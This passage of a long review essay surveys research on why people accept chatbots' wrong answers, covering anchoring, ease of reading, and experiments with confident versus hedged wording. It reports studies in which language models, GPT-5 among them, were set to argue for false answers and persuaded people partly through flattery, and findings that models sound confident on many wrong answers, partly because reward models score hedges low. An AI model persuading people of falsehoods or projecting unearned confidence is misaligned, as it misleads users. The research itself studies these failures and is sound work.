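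People noticed some errors without feedback. In the second experiment, they thought that the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes than the always-right one. In their first conversation, they were less likely to accept a false answer than a true one when the adviser disagreed with them (54% compared with 88%). Yet at the end they followed both advisers equally often. They may have felt sure enough to reject a particular claim but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues found that only people who were already confident accepted true answers clearly more often than false ones. Those who were about 50% sure accepted both almost equally often.

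Some participants in the third experiment saw only a line reading "The LLM Assistant says" followed by an answer. They adopted the assistant's last answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation with it. Without feedback, the line alone still persuaded people more often than the roughly 3% expected by chance. An unexplained answer from a machine therefore has some influence, but the conversation added much more.

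In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions. When the adviser disagreed with people in the first conversation, before it had a track record, they accepted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. The researchers didn't tell people what the adviser was, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly that it was an AI. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans.

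GPT-5's greater success at persuasion fits the prediction that people take length and technical detail as signs of expertise, but GPT-5 may also have argued better than the humans did. When arguing for true answers, humans made false statements in 35% of conversations and GPT-5 in about 5%. In the conversations with language models, the models succeeded more often when they used flattery and less often when they appealed to authority, while using mathematics didn't reliably predict success. These are correlations, and a model may cite authorities mainly when it is already losing the argument.

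Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for accuracy, and their advisers were trying to mislead, whereas most chatbot errors are accidental. The experiments also didn't vary how confident the adviser sounded, so they can't show whether an adviser that hedged its wrong answers would have kept more credibility once participants learned the truth, as the unconfident witness did.

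## Why people might stay close to the first answer they see

Even a one-line answer with no argument changed some people's minds in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. One possible reason is anchoring, in which any answer people see before judging for themselves pulls their judgement towards it. If anchoring explains why people accept a chatbot's wrong answers, seeing the answer first matters most, and how polished it is may matter very little.

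### Two explanations of anchoring

The best-known demonstration that people stay close to the first number they see is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune to get a number, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 from the wheel and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. Deference to an expert can't explain this result, because everyone saw the number come from a wheel.

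Tversky and Kahneman explain that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. People can also work out the starting point themselves. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there.

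A later version of this explanation says that people stop adjusting at the nearest value they find believable. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler (1997) object that anchors also affect estimates when they are already believable. In an experiment they cite, people estimated the price of a house listed at $74,900 after seeing a figure between $65,900 and $83,900. The figure they saw affected their estimates, even though all the figures were plausible and so nobody had a reason to adjust.

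Strack and Mussweiler instead propose selective accessibility, the idea that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. A person asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles imagines a river of that length and thinks of how far the United States stretches from north to south. If the question gives 200 miles, she may think only of Louisiana. When she then estimates the length, the facts she has just thought of come to mind most easily.

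To test this, they asked 32 students questions such as whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres (a high anchor) or 25 metres (a low anchor). The students then estimated either the same dimension or a different one, such as the gate's width. Estimates of the same dimension differed by about 1.75 standard deviations between the high and low anchors, but estimates of a different dimension differed by only 0.24. If the number alone had caused the difference, it should have affected both. The experiment was very small, though, with about eight students in each group.

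Four studies in *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999) supported the selective accessibility theory of anchoring, but Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) found no evidence for it in five experiments, reported in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*. They still regard anchoring itself as remarkably robust.

### One estimate, with and without a first guess

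Suppose a person would guess on her own that the Mississippi is 2,200 miles long, and would believe any length from 1,200 to 3,200 miles. The river is about 2,350 miles long, but a chatbot tells her it is 4,200 miles.

If she writes down her guess of 2,200 before she asks, she starts from that number. With the typical weight of advice of about 0.3, she would end at 2,200 + 0.3 × (4,200 − 2,200) = 2,800.

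If she asks the model first, she starts from its answer of 4,200. On the adjustment account, she lowers that number only until it seems believable to her, at 3,200. She would have guessed 2,200 alone, so her weight of advice is (3,200 − 2,200) / (4,200 − 2,200) = 0.5.

| Invented example | Guesses first | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,200 | 4,200 |
| Final estimate | 2,800 | 3,200 |
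| Weight of advice | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Error in miles | 450 | 850 |

A researcher couldn't calculate the second weight for a real person, because that person never stated her own guess. With a comparison group, the researcher could estimate the weight only for the group as a whole.

The result also depends on how much she knows. Someone who finds only 1,700 to 2,700 miles believable would stop at 2,700, so guessing first would help her only if she gave the advice a weight below 0.3. Someone who has no idea how long rivers are has no reason to move away from 4,200.

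### What each explanation predicts about wording

On the adjustment account, a reader's estimate depends only on the number she sees and the range of values she finds believable. "It's 4,200 miles" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's 4,200 miles" give her the same starting point, so they should lead to the same estimate. Confident wording could make her find larger numbers believable, but then she would be responding to how much the speaker seems to know, as in the authority account.

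Explanations matter more under selective accessibility, because they supply fitting facts that readers would otherwise have to think of themselves. A chatbot might add that the river rises near the Canadian border and runs to the Gulf of Mexico. Both facts are true, and they make a length of 4,200 miles easier to believe.

The reasons would have to be relevant to the question. If the Brandenburg Gate result holds, a paragraph about steamboats shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the river's length, however expert it sounds. The authority account predicts that impressive detail could raise reliance even when it is irrelevant, so an experiment could test between the two accounts by comparing relevant reasons with irrelevant detail of the same length.

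Hedges would then weaken the anchor only through the facts they mention. "I may be counting the Missouri as part of the same river" should weaken it because it gives the reader a reason to expect a smaller number, while "I'm not sure" gives her nothing new to think about.

Under either explanation, people who commit to an answer before seeing the chatbot's should be less affected by it, whether its wording is plain, hedged or polished. People who know the right answer shouldn't be affected at all. Strack and Mussweiler expected this too, but noted that nobody had tested it.

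### Giving people more time to move away from an AI's prediction

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied the adjustment account to AI advice. They reasoned that adjusting takes time, so people with more time should reject more wrong predictions.

In one study, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, using ten facts about each student, such as weekly study time and past failures. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 students while seeing predictions from an AI that the researchers had described as 85% accurate. For eight of these students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge each student.

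Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the predictions for the other students only about 10% of the time at every time limit. The estimated effect of time is imprecise because each participant saw just two reversed predictions at each limit.

Rastogi and colleagues treat agreement with the AI as a measure of anchoring. Their mathematical model is a version of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence, in which a biased person gives the AI's prediction too much weight. If a person sees no reason beforehand to expect a pass or a fail, and judges the facts about the student correctly, it reduces to

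odds of a pass = odds from the student's record × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β

where β is 1 for a rational person and above 1 for an anchored one. Suppose the record makes a pass four times as likely as a fail, but the AI predicts a fail. Someone who thinks the AI is right twice as often as it is wrong should calculate 4 × 1/2 = 2, which favours a pass, so she disagrees with the AI. If her β is 3, she gets 4 × (1/2)³ = 0.5 and goes along with it.

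But a rational person who believed the AI was 85% accurate would get 4 × (0.15/0.85), or about 0.7, and would also agree with it. Agreement therefore can't show whether people were anchored or simply believed what the researchers told them. An AI's prediction, unlike the number from the wheel of fortune, is evidence, and following it is often sensible.

The second experiment, with 479 people, gives better evidence that seeing the AI's prediction can do harm. The AI was right 60% of the time. When it had low confidence and was wrong about a student, people who worked alone with 25 seconds per student were right 61.8% of the time. People who had the same 25 seconds but could see the prediction were right only 37.5% of the time, so the extra time clearly didn't remove the prediction's influence.

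Another group also had 25 seconds for these students, but saw the AI's confidence labelled "low" or "high". Its accuracy on the same cases was higher, at 43.8%. No group saw the labels without the changes in time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, the adjustment account doesn't explain why a label would matter, while people who treat the prediction as evidence should give less weight to one marked "low". Accuracy over all the students was about 61 to 62% in every group, with or without the AI.

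Other research casts doubt on the idea that time helps people move away from an anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 898 people. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a figure that was half or twice the real one. Estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after high figures than after low ones, but a two-minute limit did not reliably change this gap. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

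Having 25 seconds instead of 10 may have helped Rastogi and colleagues' participants simply by letting them study the facts about each student more carefully. The effort account predicts that people will reject more wrong answers when checking is easier.

### Answering before seeing the advice

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether committing to an answer before seeing AI advice weakens the advice's effect. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment and could then revise it.

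When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its assessment from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer before seeing it. The difference was modest, the groups were small, and the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07).

Answering first also made the radiologists less likely to follow correct advice. For the findings on which experts disagree least, the researchers compared accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

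| Accuracy on these findings | AI shown at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% for people who saw the AI right away and 90% for those who answered first. Answering first didn't take longer.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. When the AI disagreed with them, they revised their diagnosis only 5% of the time. They may have anchored on their own first answer. Fogliato and colleagues also mention research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision they have made. Since the AI was more accurate than the radiologists (94%), sticking to their own answers wasn't always an advantage.

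Fogliato and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed. Of three similar experiments with laypeople, one found that answering before seeing the advice slightly improved accuracy, one found no anchoring, and one found that answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice.

Forming an answer first seems to protect people less when the adviser argues with them. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, many participants gave up a right answer they had been sure of after one conversation with the adviser. The radiologists saw only flags and percentages and couldn't get a reply to an objection.

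### Numbers, choices and open questions

In the abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman limit their claim about adjustment to numerical prediction, where they say people usually adjust from an anchor when a relevant value is available. The evidence is weaker for other judgements. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) note that studies of preferences, such as how much people would pay for a product, have had inconsistent results.

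Even factual questions may not produce anchoring if the answer isn't a number. In one of the studies by Röseler and colleagues, 60 people chose between two options about the letters in a grid, and the anchoring effect disappeared. When people answered on a visual scale, the results were mixed. These findings pose a difficulty for Rastogi and colleagues, whose participants chose between "pass" and "fail", with no halfway point where someone could stop adjusting too soon.

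Many questions that people ask chatbots don't call for a number or a choice from a short list. Someone who asks what a contract clause means, or what to do about a moral dilemma, may have no view to compare with the answer. If she accepts it, we could equally well describe this as staying at the anchor or as believing what she read. Selective accessibility fits such cases better than adjustment does, because a suggested reading of a clause can bring to mind facts that support it. But the evidence for selective accessibility comes mainly from questions about numbers, and even there other researchers have failed to find it.

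Anchoring also can't explain why people would respond differently to two wordings of the same answer, unless one wording adds reasons. If people accept "It's four" more often than "I'm not sure, but I think it's four", something other than the anchor must cause the difference, because both wordings give them the same number at the same moment.

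## Why people might take ease of reading for truth

According to the processing fluency account, people judge whether a statement is true partly by how easy it is to take in, so a claim in short, familiar words should seem truer than the same claim in difficult prose. Unlike anchoring, this account concerns the wording of an answer.

### Two meanings of "fluency"

People who write about chatbots usually use "fluency" to mean linguistic fluency, the polish of the text, while psychologists who study reading usually mean processing fluency, how easy the text feels to read. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) follows a review by Alter and Oppenheimer in describing processing fluency as the feeling of ease or difficulty that accompanies a mental process. A page of a law textbook is equally polished whoever reads it, but a judge will find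 it easier to read than a teenager will.

Here are four invented versions of the wrong answer to the DNA question, as they might seem to someone who never studied biology:

| Wording | Linguistic fluency | Processing fluency |
|---|---|---|
| It's four. | High | High |
| Four. The 256 possible tetranucleotides are sufficient to specify all twenty proteinogenic amino acids. | High | Low |
| its four cos dna has four letters | Low | Fairly high |
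| Four the bases which for amino acid each is coding by. | Low | Low |

An author who uses experiments on ease of reading to show that people believe chatbots because the text is "fluent" assumes that polished text is easy to read. That may often be true, but the technical answer about tetranucleotides is polished and hard to read, and a longer one would be harder.

Ease of reading also has several causes. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between letters and background, fonts, handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent, all of which affect how easily people make out the words. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) distinguishes this perceptual ease from conceptual ease, which people feel when the ideas in a statement come readily to mind. A chatbot normally shows all its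 answers in the same font and colour, so its wording mainly affects how easily people understand what it says. Many of the classic experiments changed only how a statement looked or whether it was repeated, so they are indirect evidence about wording.

### How ease could turn into belief

Suppose someone who has never heard of Osorno reads "Osorno is in Chile" in blue letters on a white screen. The letters stand out, so she reads the sentence quickly. She feels that it was easy to read but doesn't think about why, so she attributes the ease to the statement instead of the colour of the letters. Statements she knows to be true usually feel easy to read too, so she decides that Osorno is probably in Chile.

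A reader takes ease of reading for truth when she attributes the feeling of ease to the statement. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, explain this by saying that people are more sensitive to their feelings than to what caused them. According to Mohsenin and Munz (2025), in *Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice*, Alter and Oppenheimer's review similarly explains that people rate things lower when they are hard to read because they mistake the difficulty of reading for a fault in the thing they are judging.

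In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Half of the statements named well-known cities and half named obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading affects judgements of truth even when people haven't seen the easier statements more often.

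The colour of a sentence doesn't affect whether its claim about geography is true, so this is good evidence that ease of reading can affect belief. But the effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, which is roughly a quarter of the effect an older meta-analysis found for repeating a statement.

People may also take ease of reading as a sign that they have come across the statement before. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2011) discuss research suggesting that familiarity matters more than repetition itself. Mikell and Powell explain that relying on familiarity could be sensible because, if a statement feels familiar, somebody probably said it, and people generally try to say true things.

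Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposes that people learn from experience to connect ease of reading with truth. For example, a child meets the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" many times but hardly ever meets any particular false sentence about the French capital, so the true one becomes easier to read. On this view, people use ease as they would any other clue that has usually worked.

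If people learned to connect ease with truth, they should be able to learn a different connection. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, found that repetition automatically makes statements easier to process, but that people don't interpret this ease automatically. In their second experiment, people changed their interpretation when ease became a sign of something else. People could learn from using chatbots that ease means little, since chatbots can make false answers as easy to read as true ones. But they would need feedback to learn this, as participants did with the unreliable adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

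### Statements that people have seen before

Most of the evidence that ease affects belief comes from studies of repetition. In a typical experiment, people read a list of trivia statements, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days". Later they rate how true the statements in a second list are, some repeated from the first list and some new. People usually rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The most common explanation is that people find repeated statements easier to process and take this ease as a sign that they are true.

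*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 366 effects and 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found significant results in 96% of studies, so Ye and colleagues worried that researchers had published mainly the studies that worked. After correcting for signs of this bias, they estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), meaning that the average truth rating was 0.37 standard deviations higher for repeated statements than for new ones. If ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time.

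What people did when they first read a statement made a large difference:

| First encounter with the statement | Effect of repetition (g) |
|---|---|
| People simply read or heard it | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 |
| People judged whether it was true | 0.10 |
| A cue indicated that it was false | −0.18 |

The negative number means that people later rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. These averages come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways, but the effect of judging truth remained when Ye and colleagues controlled for the other features they had recorded. Cues that expressed doubt, such as "it is unlikely that", had an average effect of −0.57. However, that average comes from only seven effects, and Hassan and Barber cite a study in which repetition increased belief even in statements first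 presented with a doubtful qualifier.

Repetition can make a claim more believable without overriding people's existing views. Jiang and colleagues showed people who accept climate science a mixture of claims, including some that matched climate sceptics' views. Fifteen minutes later, people rated the sceptical claims they had seen about half a point more believable, on a six-point scale, than sceptical claims they hadn't seen. They still found claims that agreed with climate science more believable.

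Repetition also raised ratings of true and false statements by similar amounts (g = 0.46 and 0.33, not reliably different). If the ease of a chatbot's wording works the same way, it will raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as the polished wording does in the 100-answer example.

Each further repetition of a statement adds less to people's belief in it. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, and asked them a week later how true the statements were. Belief kept rising with the number of repetitions, but the largest increase came from seeing a statement for the second time.

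Research on repetition and belief may have little bearing on a chatbot that repeats its main claim in the introduction and summary of an answer. In a study that Hassan and Barber describe, Koch and Zerback put a claim about microcredit into a newspaper interview one, three, five or seven times. Their analysis suggested that repetition made the claim seem truer but also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief in it.

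### Why repetition may not be just about ease

A statement is easier to read the second time, but the reader has also already thought about its content. Unkelbach and Rom proposed in their referential theory that a statement seems true if the ideas in it fit together in the reader's memory, and that reading it strengthens the links between them. In this theory, ease of reading is a result of those links.

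Mikell and Powell point out that ease alone can't explain well why people who have read a statement rate a new statement that contradicts it as less true. In one experiment by Unkelbach and Rom, people responded to these contradictions faster than to unrelated new statements. If they had judged only by ease, they should have rated the contradictions as truer.

In three experiments with 1,020 people, Mikell and Powell used pairs of statements connected only by inference. In one pair, the first statement was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, and the second was that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Readers could notice the conflict only by inferring that Columbia had astronauts on board. Reading the first statement in a pair affected how true people thought the second was, so they had apparently come to believe some of what they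 read.

The effect of 0.37 in the meta-analysis is therefore a poor guide to how much simple wording would increase belief in a chatbot's answer. It includes every effect of having read a statement before, and a well-written answer that people see for the first time would have only the part due to ease of reading. The colour experiment isolates ease better, and its effect was about a third as large.

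### Trusting sellers with easy names

Ease of reading can affect trust in a source as well as belief in a statement. In *Make It Short and Easy*, Silva, Chrobot and colleagues (2017) ran ten experiments with 608 people on how much they trusted eBay sellers. In the first, 58 people rated their trust in invented sellers from 1 to 10. Sellers with easy usernames, such as SIBU, averaged 5.18, and those with hard ones, such as VLEGTIQCLAPL, averaged 3.97. Good customer ratings raised trust a little more than easy names did, from 3.69 to 5.44, but names still affected trust when the ratings were visible.

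The hard-to-pronounce names in this experiment were also longer. In a later experiment, Silva and colleagues varied the two features separately and found that people trusted sellers more if their names were easy to pronounce, and also if their names were short.

People could have trusted sellers with hard names less because they assumed that only a careless person would choose a name like VLEGTIQCLAPL. To test this, the researchers told 40 people that some sellers had chosen their own names and that eBay's software had generated the others. On a scale from 1 to 9, the gap in trust between easy and hard names was 0.93 points when people thought the sellers had chosen the names and 0.54 points when they thought the software had. So some of the effect seems to come from what people infer about the seller from the choice of name, but more than half of it remained when people thought the seller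 hadn't chosen the name.

The last experiment is the most similar to reading a chatbot's text because it changed how easy a description was to read. Silva and colleagues showed 99 students web pages offering two cameras. One camera's description was in a clear style and the other's was in a style that was hard to read, for example with italics and low contrast. They swapped the styles for half the students. Students gave ratings from 1 to 7.

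| Average trust in the seller | Easy to read | Hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Seller B | 5.33 | 4.49 |
| Seller C | 5.31 | 3.73 |

Students also thought the information was more reliable when it was easy to read, and said they were more likely to buy from that seller. But a seller who uses pale italics on a web page may really be careless, and this experiment didn't rule out that explanation, as the one with computer-generated names did. Both styles used the same words, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when a text uses simpler words.

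### Easier than what?

A sentence feels easy to read only by comparison with something else. Mikell and Powell call the experience of fluency "inherently relative". Hassan and Barber mixed repeated and new statements in one list because the mixture makes people more likely to rate the repeated statements as truer.

In one experiment by Silva and colleagues, people rated 30 sellers twice. Their trust didn't reliably increase the second time, although people usually like things more when they have seen them before. In another experiment, the second round mixed the 30 old sellers with 30 new ones, and people trusted the old ones slightly more (4.70 compared with 4.61). Silva and colleagues think the first experiment gave people no differences in ease to notice because every seller was repeated.

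The evidence for this limit is less clear in the meta-analysis. The size of the illusory truth effect was 0.38 when each person judged both repeated and new statements and 0.17 when separate groups judged them. However, only five effects came from separate groups, and the difference wasn't reliable.

The limit matters for chatbots because their answers tend to be similar in style. Someone who reads only chatbot answers all afternoon may stop noticing how easy they are to read. If she then opened a difficult textbook, she would notice the difference, and the textbook's claims might seem less convincing.

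### Noticing where the ease comes from

If people believe easy-to-read statements because they mistake the cause of the ease, they should stop relying on that ease once they know its real cause. Psychologists call this discounting. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) explain that if the source of ease is conspicuous, people may correctly attribute the feeling to it, and the effect on belief may disappear.

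Experiments that tell people why something feels easy to read have had mixed results. Silva and colleagues warned some participants that sellers' usernames differed in how easy they were to pronounce, that this had nothing to do with trustworthiness, and that they should try to ignore it. Others got the same warning about length. Neither warning made a difference, and people still trusted sellers with short, easy names more.

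Mohsenin and Munz asked 602 people to choose between two kitchen appliances, one of which had a recommendation but worse features. Of those who read the descriptions in a clear font, 18.0% chose the recommended appliance, compared with 34.5% of those who read them in a hard-to-read font. When the researchers warned people that the hard-to-read font would make the text harder to read, 24.5% chose it, so the warning removed about 60% of the difference.

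Silva and colleagues warned people not to use a feature of the names, but people who don't realise that a name's ease is affecting them can't easily follow that advice. Mohsenin and Munz's warning explained the difficulty people were about to feel. This could be why it worked better, but the two studies also measured different things (trust and choice), and one warning was about ease while the other was about difficulty.

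General warnings don't seem to help much. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, telling people that some statements were false didn't reliably shrink the illusory truth effect, whether the warning came before the first reading or before the final ratings. The line below a chatbot's answer saying that it can make mistakes is a warning of this kind, and it doesn't mention ease of reading.

### Do hard-to-read fonts make people think harder?

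If ease makes people believe things, difficulty might make them think more carefully. *Overcoming Intuition* (Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007) reported four experiments that supported this idea. People who read in a faint or awkward font, or while frowning, relied less on rules of thumb and did better on logic problems. The paper concluded that difficulty alerts people to check their first thoughts.

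Other researchers couldn't confirm that hard-to-read fonts help people reason better. Mohsenin and Munz report that Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled data from 16 experiments and found no evidence that these fonts improved performance on logic problems or on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball puzzle. Thompson and colleagues (2013) also found no connection between ease of reading and analytic thinking.

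Mohsenin and Munz suspected that hard-to-read text could even have the opposite effect when people choose between products. They ran six preregistered experiments in which one product had better features and the other had a better-known brand, a preferred country of origin or a recommendation. In the first, with 601 people, 24.2% chose the better-known blender when the font was easy to read and 35.1% when it was hard to read. In the second, 1,807 people entered a lottery to win the product they chose, which gave them a reason to choose well. The result was similar, at 54.2% with the easy font and 64.4% with the hard one.

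In the last experiment, 604 people saw two toasters. Some had to say which they would buy, and others had to say which had the better features:

| Picked the recommended toaster | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|
| Which would you buy? | 19.9% | 40.4% |
| Which has better features? | 9.9% | 15.9% |

The font clearly affected which toaster people would buy. Its effect on answers to the question that had a right answer was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13).

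These results therefore give little support to the idea that making a chatbot's answers harder to read would reduce overreliance. A tired reader might just follow the answer's conclusion. But the results don't refute the claim that people believe easy-to-read statements more. A hard-to-read font could make "Osorno is in Chile" seem less true without making readers think more carefully about whether it is.

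### What the account predicts for chatbots

A simple formula brings the main claims together:

change in belief = k × (1 − m) × (ease − usual ease)

Here "usual ease" is how easy the reader has recently found other texts, k is how strongly she has learned to connect ease with truth, and m is the share of the feeling of ease she attributes to an irrelevant cause. Suppose ease runs from 0 to 10, k is 2 percentage points of belief, and a plain answer scores 8 while a technical one scores 4.

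| Invented example | Plain answer | Technical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reader used to both styles (usual ease 6) | +4 | −4 |
| Reader used to plain answers (usual ease 8) | 0 | −8 |
| Used to both, attributes 60% of the feeling to the style | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Has learned that ease isn't a sign of truth (k = 0) | 0 | 0 |

In every row except the last, the reader believes the plain answer more than the technical one. Wording the same claim more simply should therefore raise belief, provided that no reasons or qualifications are lost. The authority account predicts that simplifying the tetranucleotide answer would lower belief in it. An experiment could test this by giving people who don't know biology the same wrong answer in simple and difficult words, then asking how hard it was to read and how much the author seems to know.

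The fluency account predicts that a longer answer will be more convincing only if people find it easier to read. Extra sentences add reading, and if they contain unfamiliar terms the answer will feel harder. But a sentence that explains an unfamiliar term might make the rest easier.

Telling people why a text is easy to read should shrink the effect, and should remove it if they attribute all of the ease to that cause. A note above an answer could read, "Our software rewrites every answer in simple words." This would explain the ease without indicating whether the chatbot is an expert. The experiments with usernames suggest that the note might fail, but the one with kitchen appliances suggests that it might partly work.

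People who mistake ease of reading for truth may sincerely think they have judged a statement on its merits, so paying them to be accurate should help less than it would if they were just saving effort. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the illusory truth effect persisted when people had a financial incentive to be accurate.

Ease of reading explains little about the effect of hedges. "I'm not sure, but I think it's four" has a few more words than "It's four", but almost anyone can read both without effort. So if the hedged answer were much less convincing, the reason would have to be what the extra words mean.

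## Experiments that vary confident and hedged wording

Researchers have varied how sure a chatbot sounds to test how people respond to hedges. They have also tested general warnings, such as a line under the chat window reading "AI can make mistakes".

A hedge applies to a specific answer, so it can help readers tell doubtful answers from sound ones. A general warning is the same under every answer. It may make readers more doubtful or more careful, but they can only get better at telling right answers from wrong ones by checking the answers themselves.

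### Reacting to the opening words alone

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people 106 hard questions about capital cities, such as Palau's. Participants saw only the first few words of a reply from a fictional AI called Marvin, then chose whether to rely on its answer or look up the capital themselves later.

People relied on the chatbot Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it opened with an expression of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", or with a plain phrase, such as "The answer is". When it opened with an expression of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. People apparently treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one, so a chatbot doesn't have to claim certainty for people to rely on it.

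These figures probably exaggerate the effect of a hedge in ordinary use. Participants could judge only by the opening words, because they never saw an answer and were unlikely to know the capital. They also only had to say they would look the answer up, which took no effort. In the checking rule, this means c was close to zero, so even a small doubt would make checking worthwhile.

In three further settings, each with 25 new people, participants saw Marvin's full answers for 50 rounds and got feedback after every decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking up the answer instead. In one setting, Marvin sounded certain only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong. In the early rounds, participants relied on 94% of the certain answers and 7% of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied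 on 99% and almost 1%. If the anchoring account were right, a bare hedge shouldn't matter much when people can see the answer either way, so this result counts against it. However, participants were choosing whether to rely on an answer, not adjusting an estimate.

In the other two settings, Marvin's wording misled people five times during the first 20 rounds and matched its accuracy after that:

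| What Marvin did five times early on | Correct decisions in the first 20 rounds | Correct decisions in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded certain about a wrong answer | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged a right answer | 66% | 98% |

People recovered completely from needless hedges but not from confident mistakes. They relied on the confident wrong answers 73% of the time, and afterwards they became slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers, although every hedged answer in that setting was wrong. After five confident mistakes, Marvin's certain phrases were a less useful guide, and its hedges seem to have been too.

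The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the worst-performing 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying. Some of those dropped may have been trying but ignored the hedges, which would make hedges look more effective than they are.

### When a hedge lowers acceptance of wrong answers only

Even if readers always react to hedges in the same way, the effect on overreliance depends on which answers the chatbot hedges. For example, a hypothetical chatbot might be right 60 times in 100, with readers accepting 90% of its unhedged answers and 10% of its hedged ones, roughly as Marvin's players did.

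| Invented chatbot | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 90% | 90% |
| Hedges 40 answers at random | 58% | 58% |
| Hedges 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones | 30% | 77% |

Random hedging makes people reject right and wrong answers equally often. The last chatbot hedges just as many answers, but its readers reject far more wrong answers than right ones. An experiment that adds hedges at random will therefore find that they lower acceptance of both right and wrong answers. This shows that people respond to hedges, not that hedges are useless. The experiment doesn't test whether real models hedge more often when they are wrong.

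In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave 284 multiple-choice questions on many subjects to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Without special instructions, only 5% of the answers expressed certainty or uncertainty. The models did so far more often when asked to, but they expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues trace this reluctance to the way developers train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of texts, and developers use their choices to build a "reward model" that predicts which text people will like. The chatbot then learns to produce text that scores well. The researchers gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each with only the opening phrase of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Among the texts people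 had compared, the rejected ones contained hedges slightly more often than the chosen ones (5.02% against 4.47%).

The people comparing the texts slightly preferred plain text to text with either hedges or expressions of certainty. But Marvin's players took plain text as certain, so training on these preferences can make a chatbot sound surer without teaching it to use expressions of certainty. The figures for the rejected texts are weaker evidence that people dislike hedges, because a text that hedges may also be less accurate or less helpful. The scores for the opening phrases avoid this problem because they compare phrases with no answer attached.

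### The same words from a different speaker

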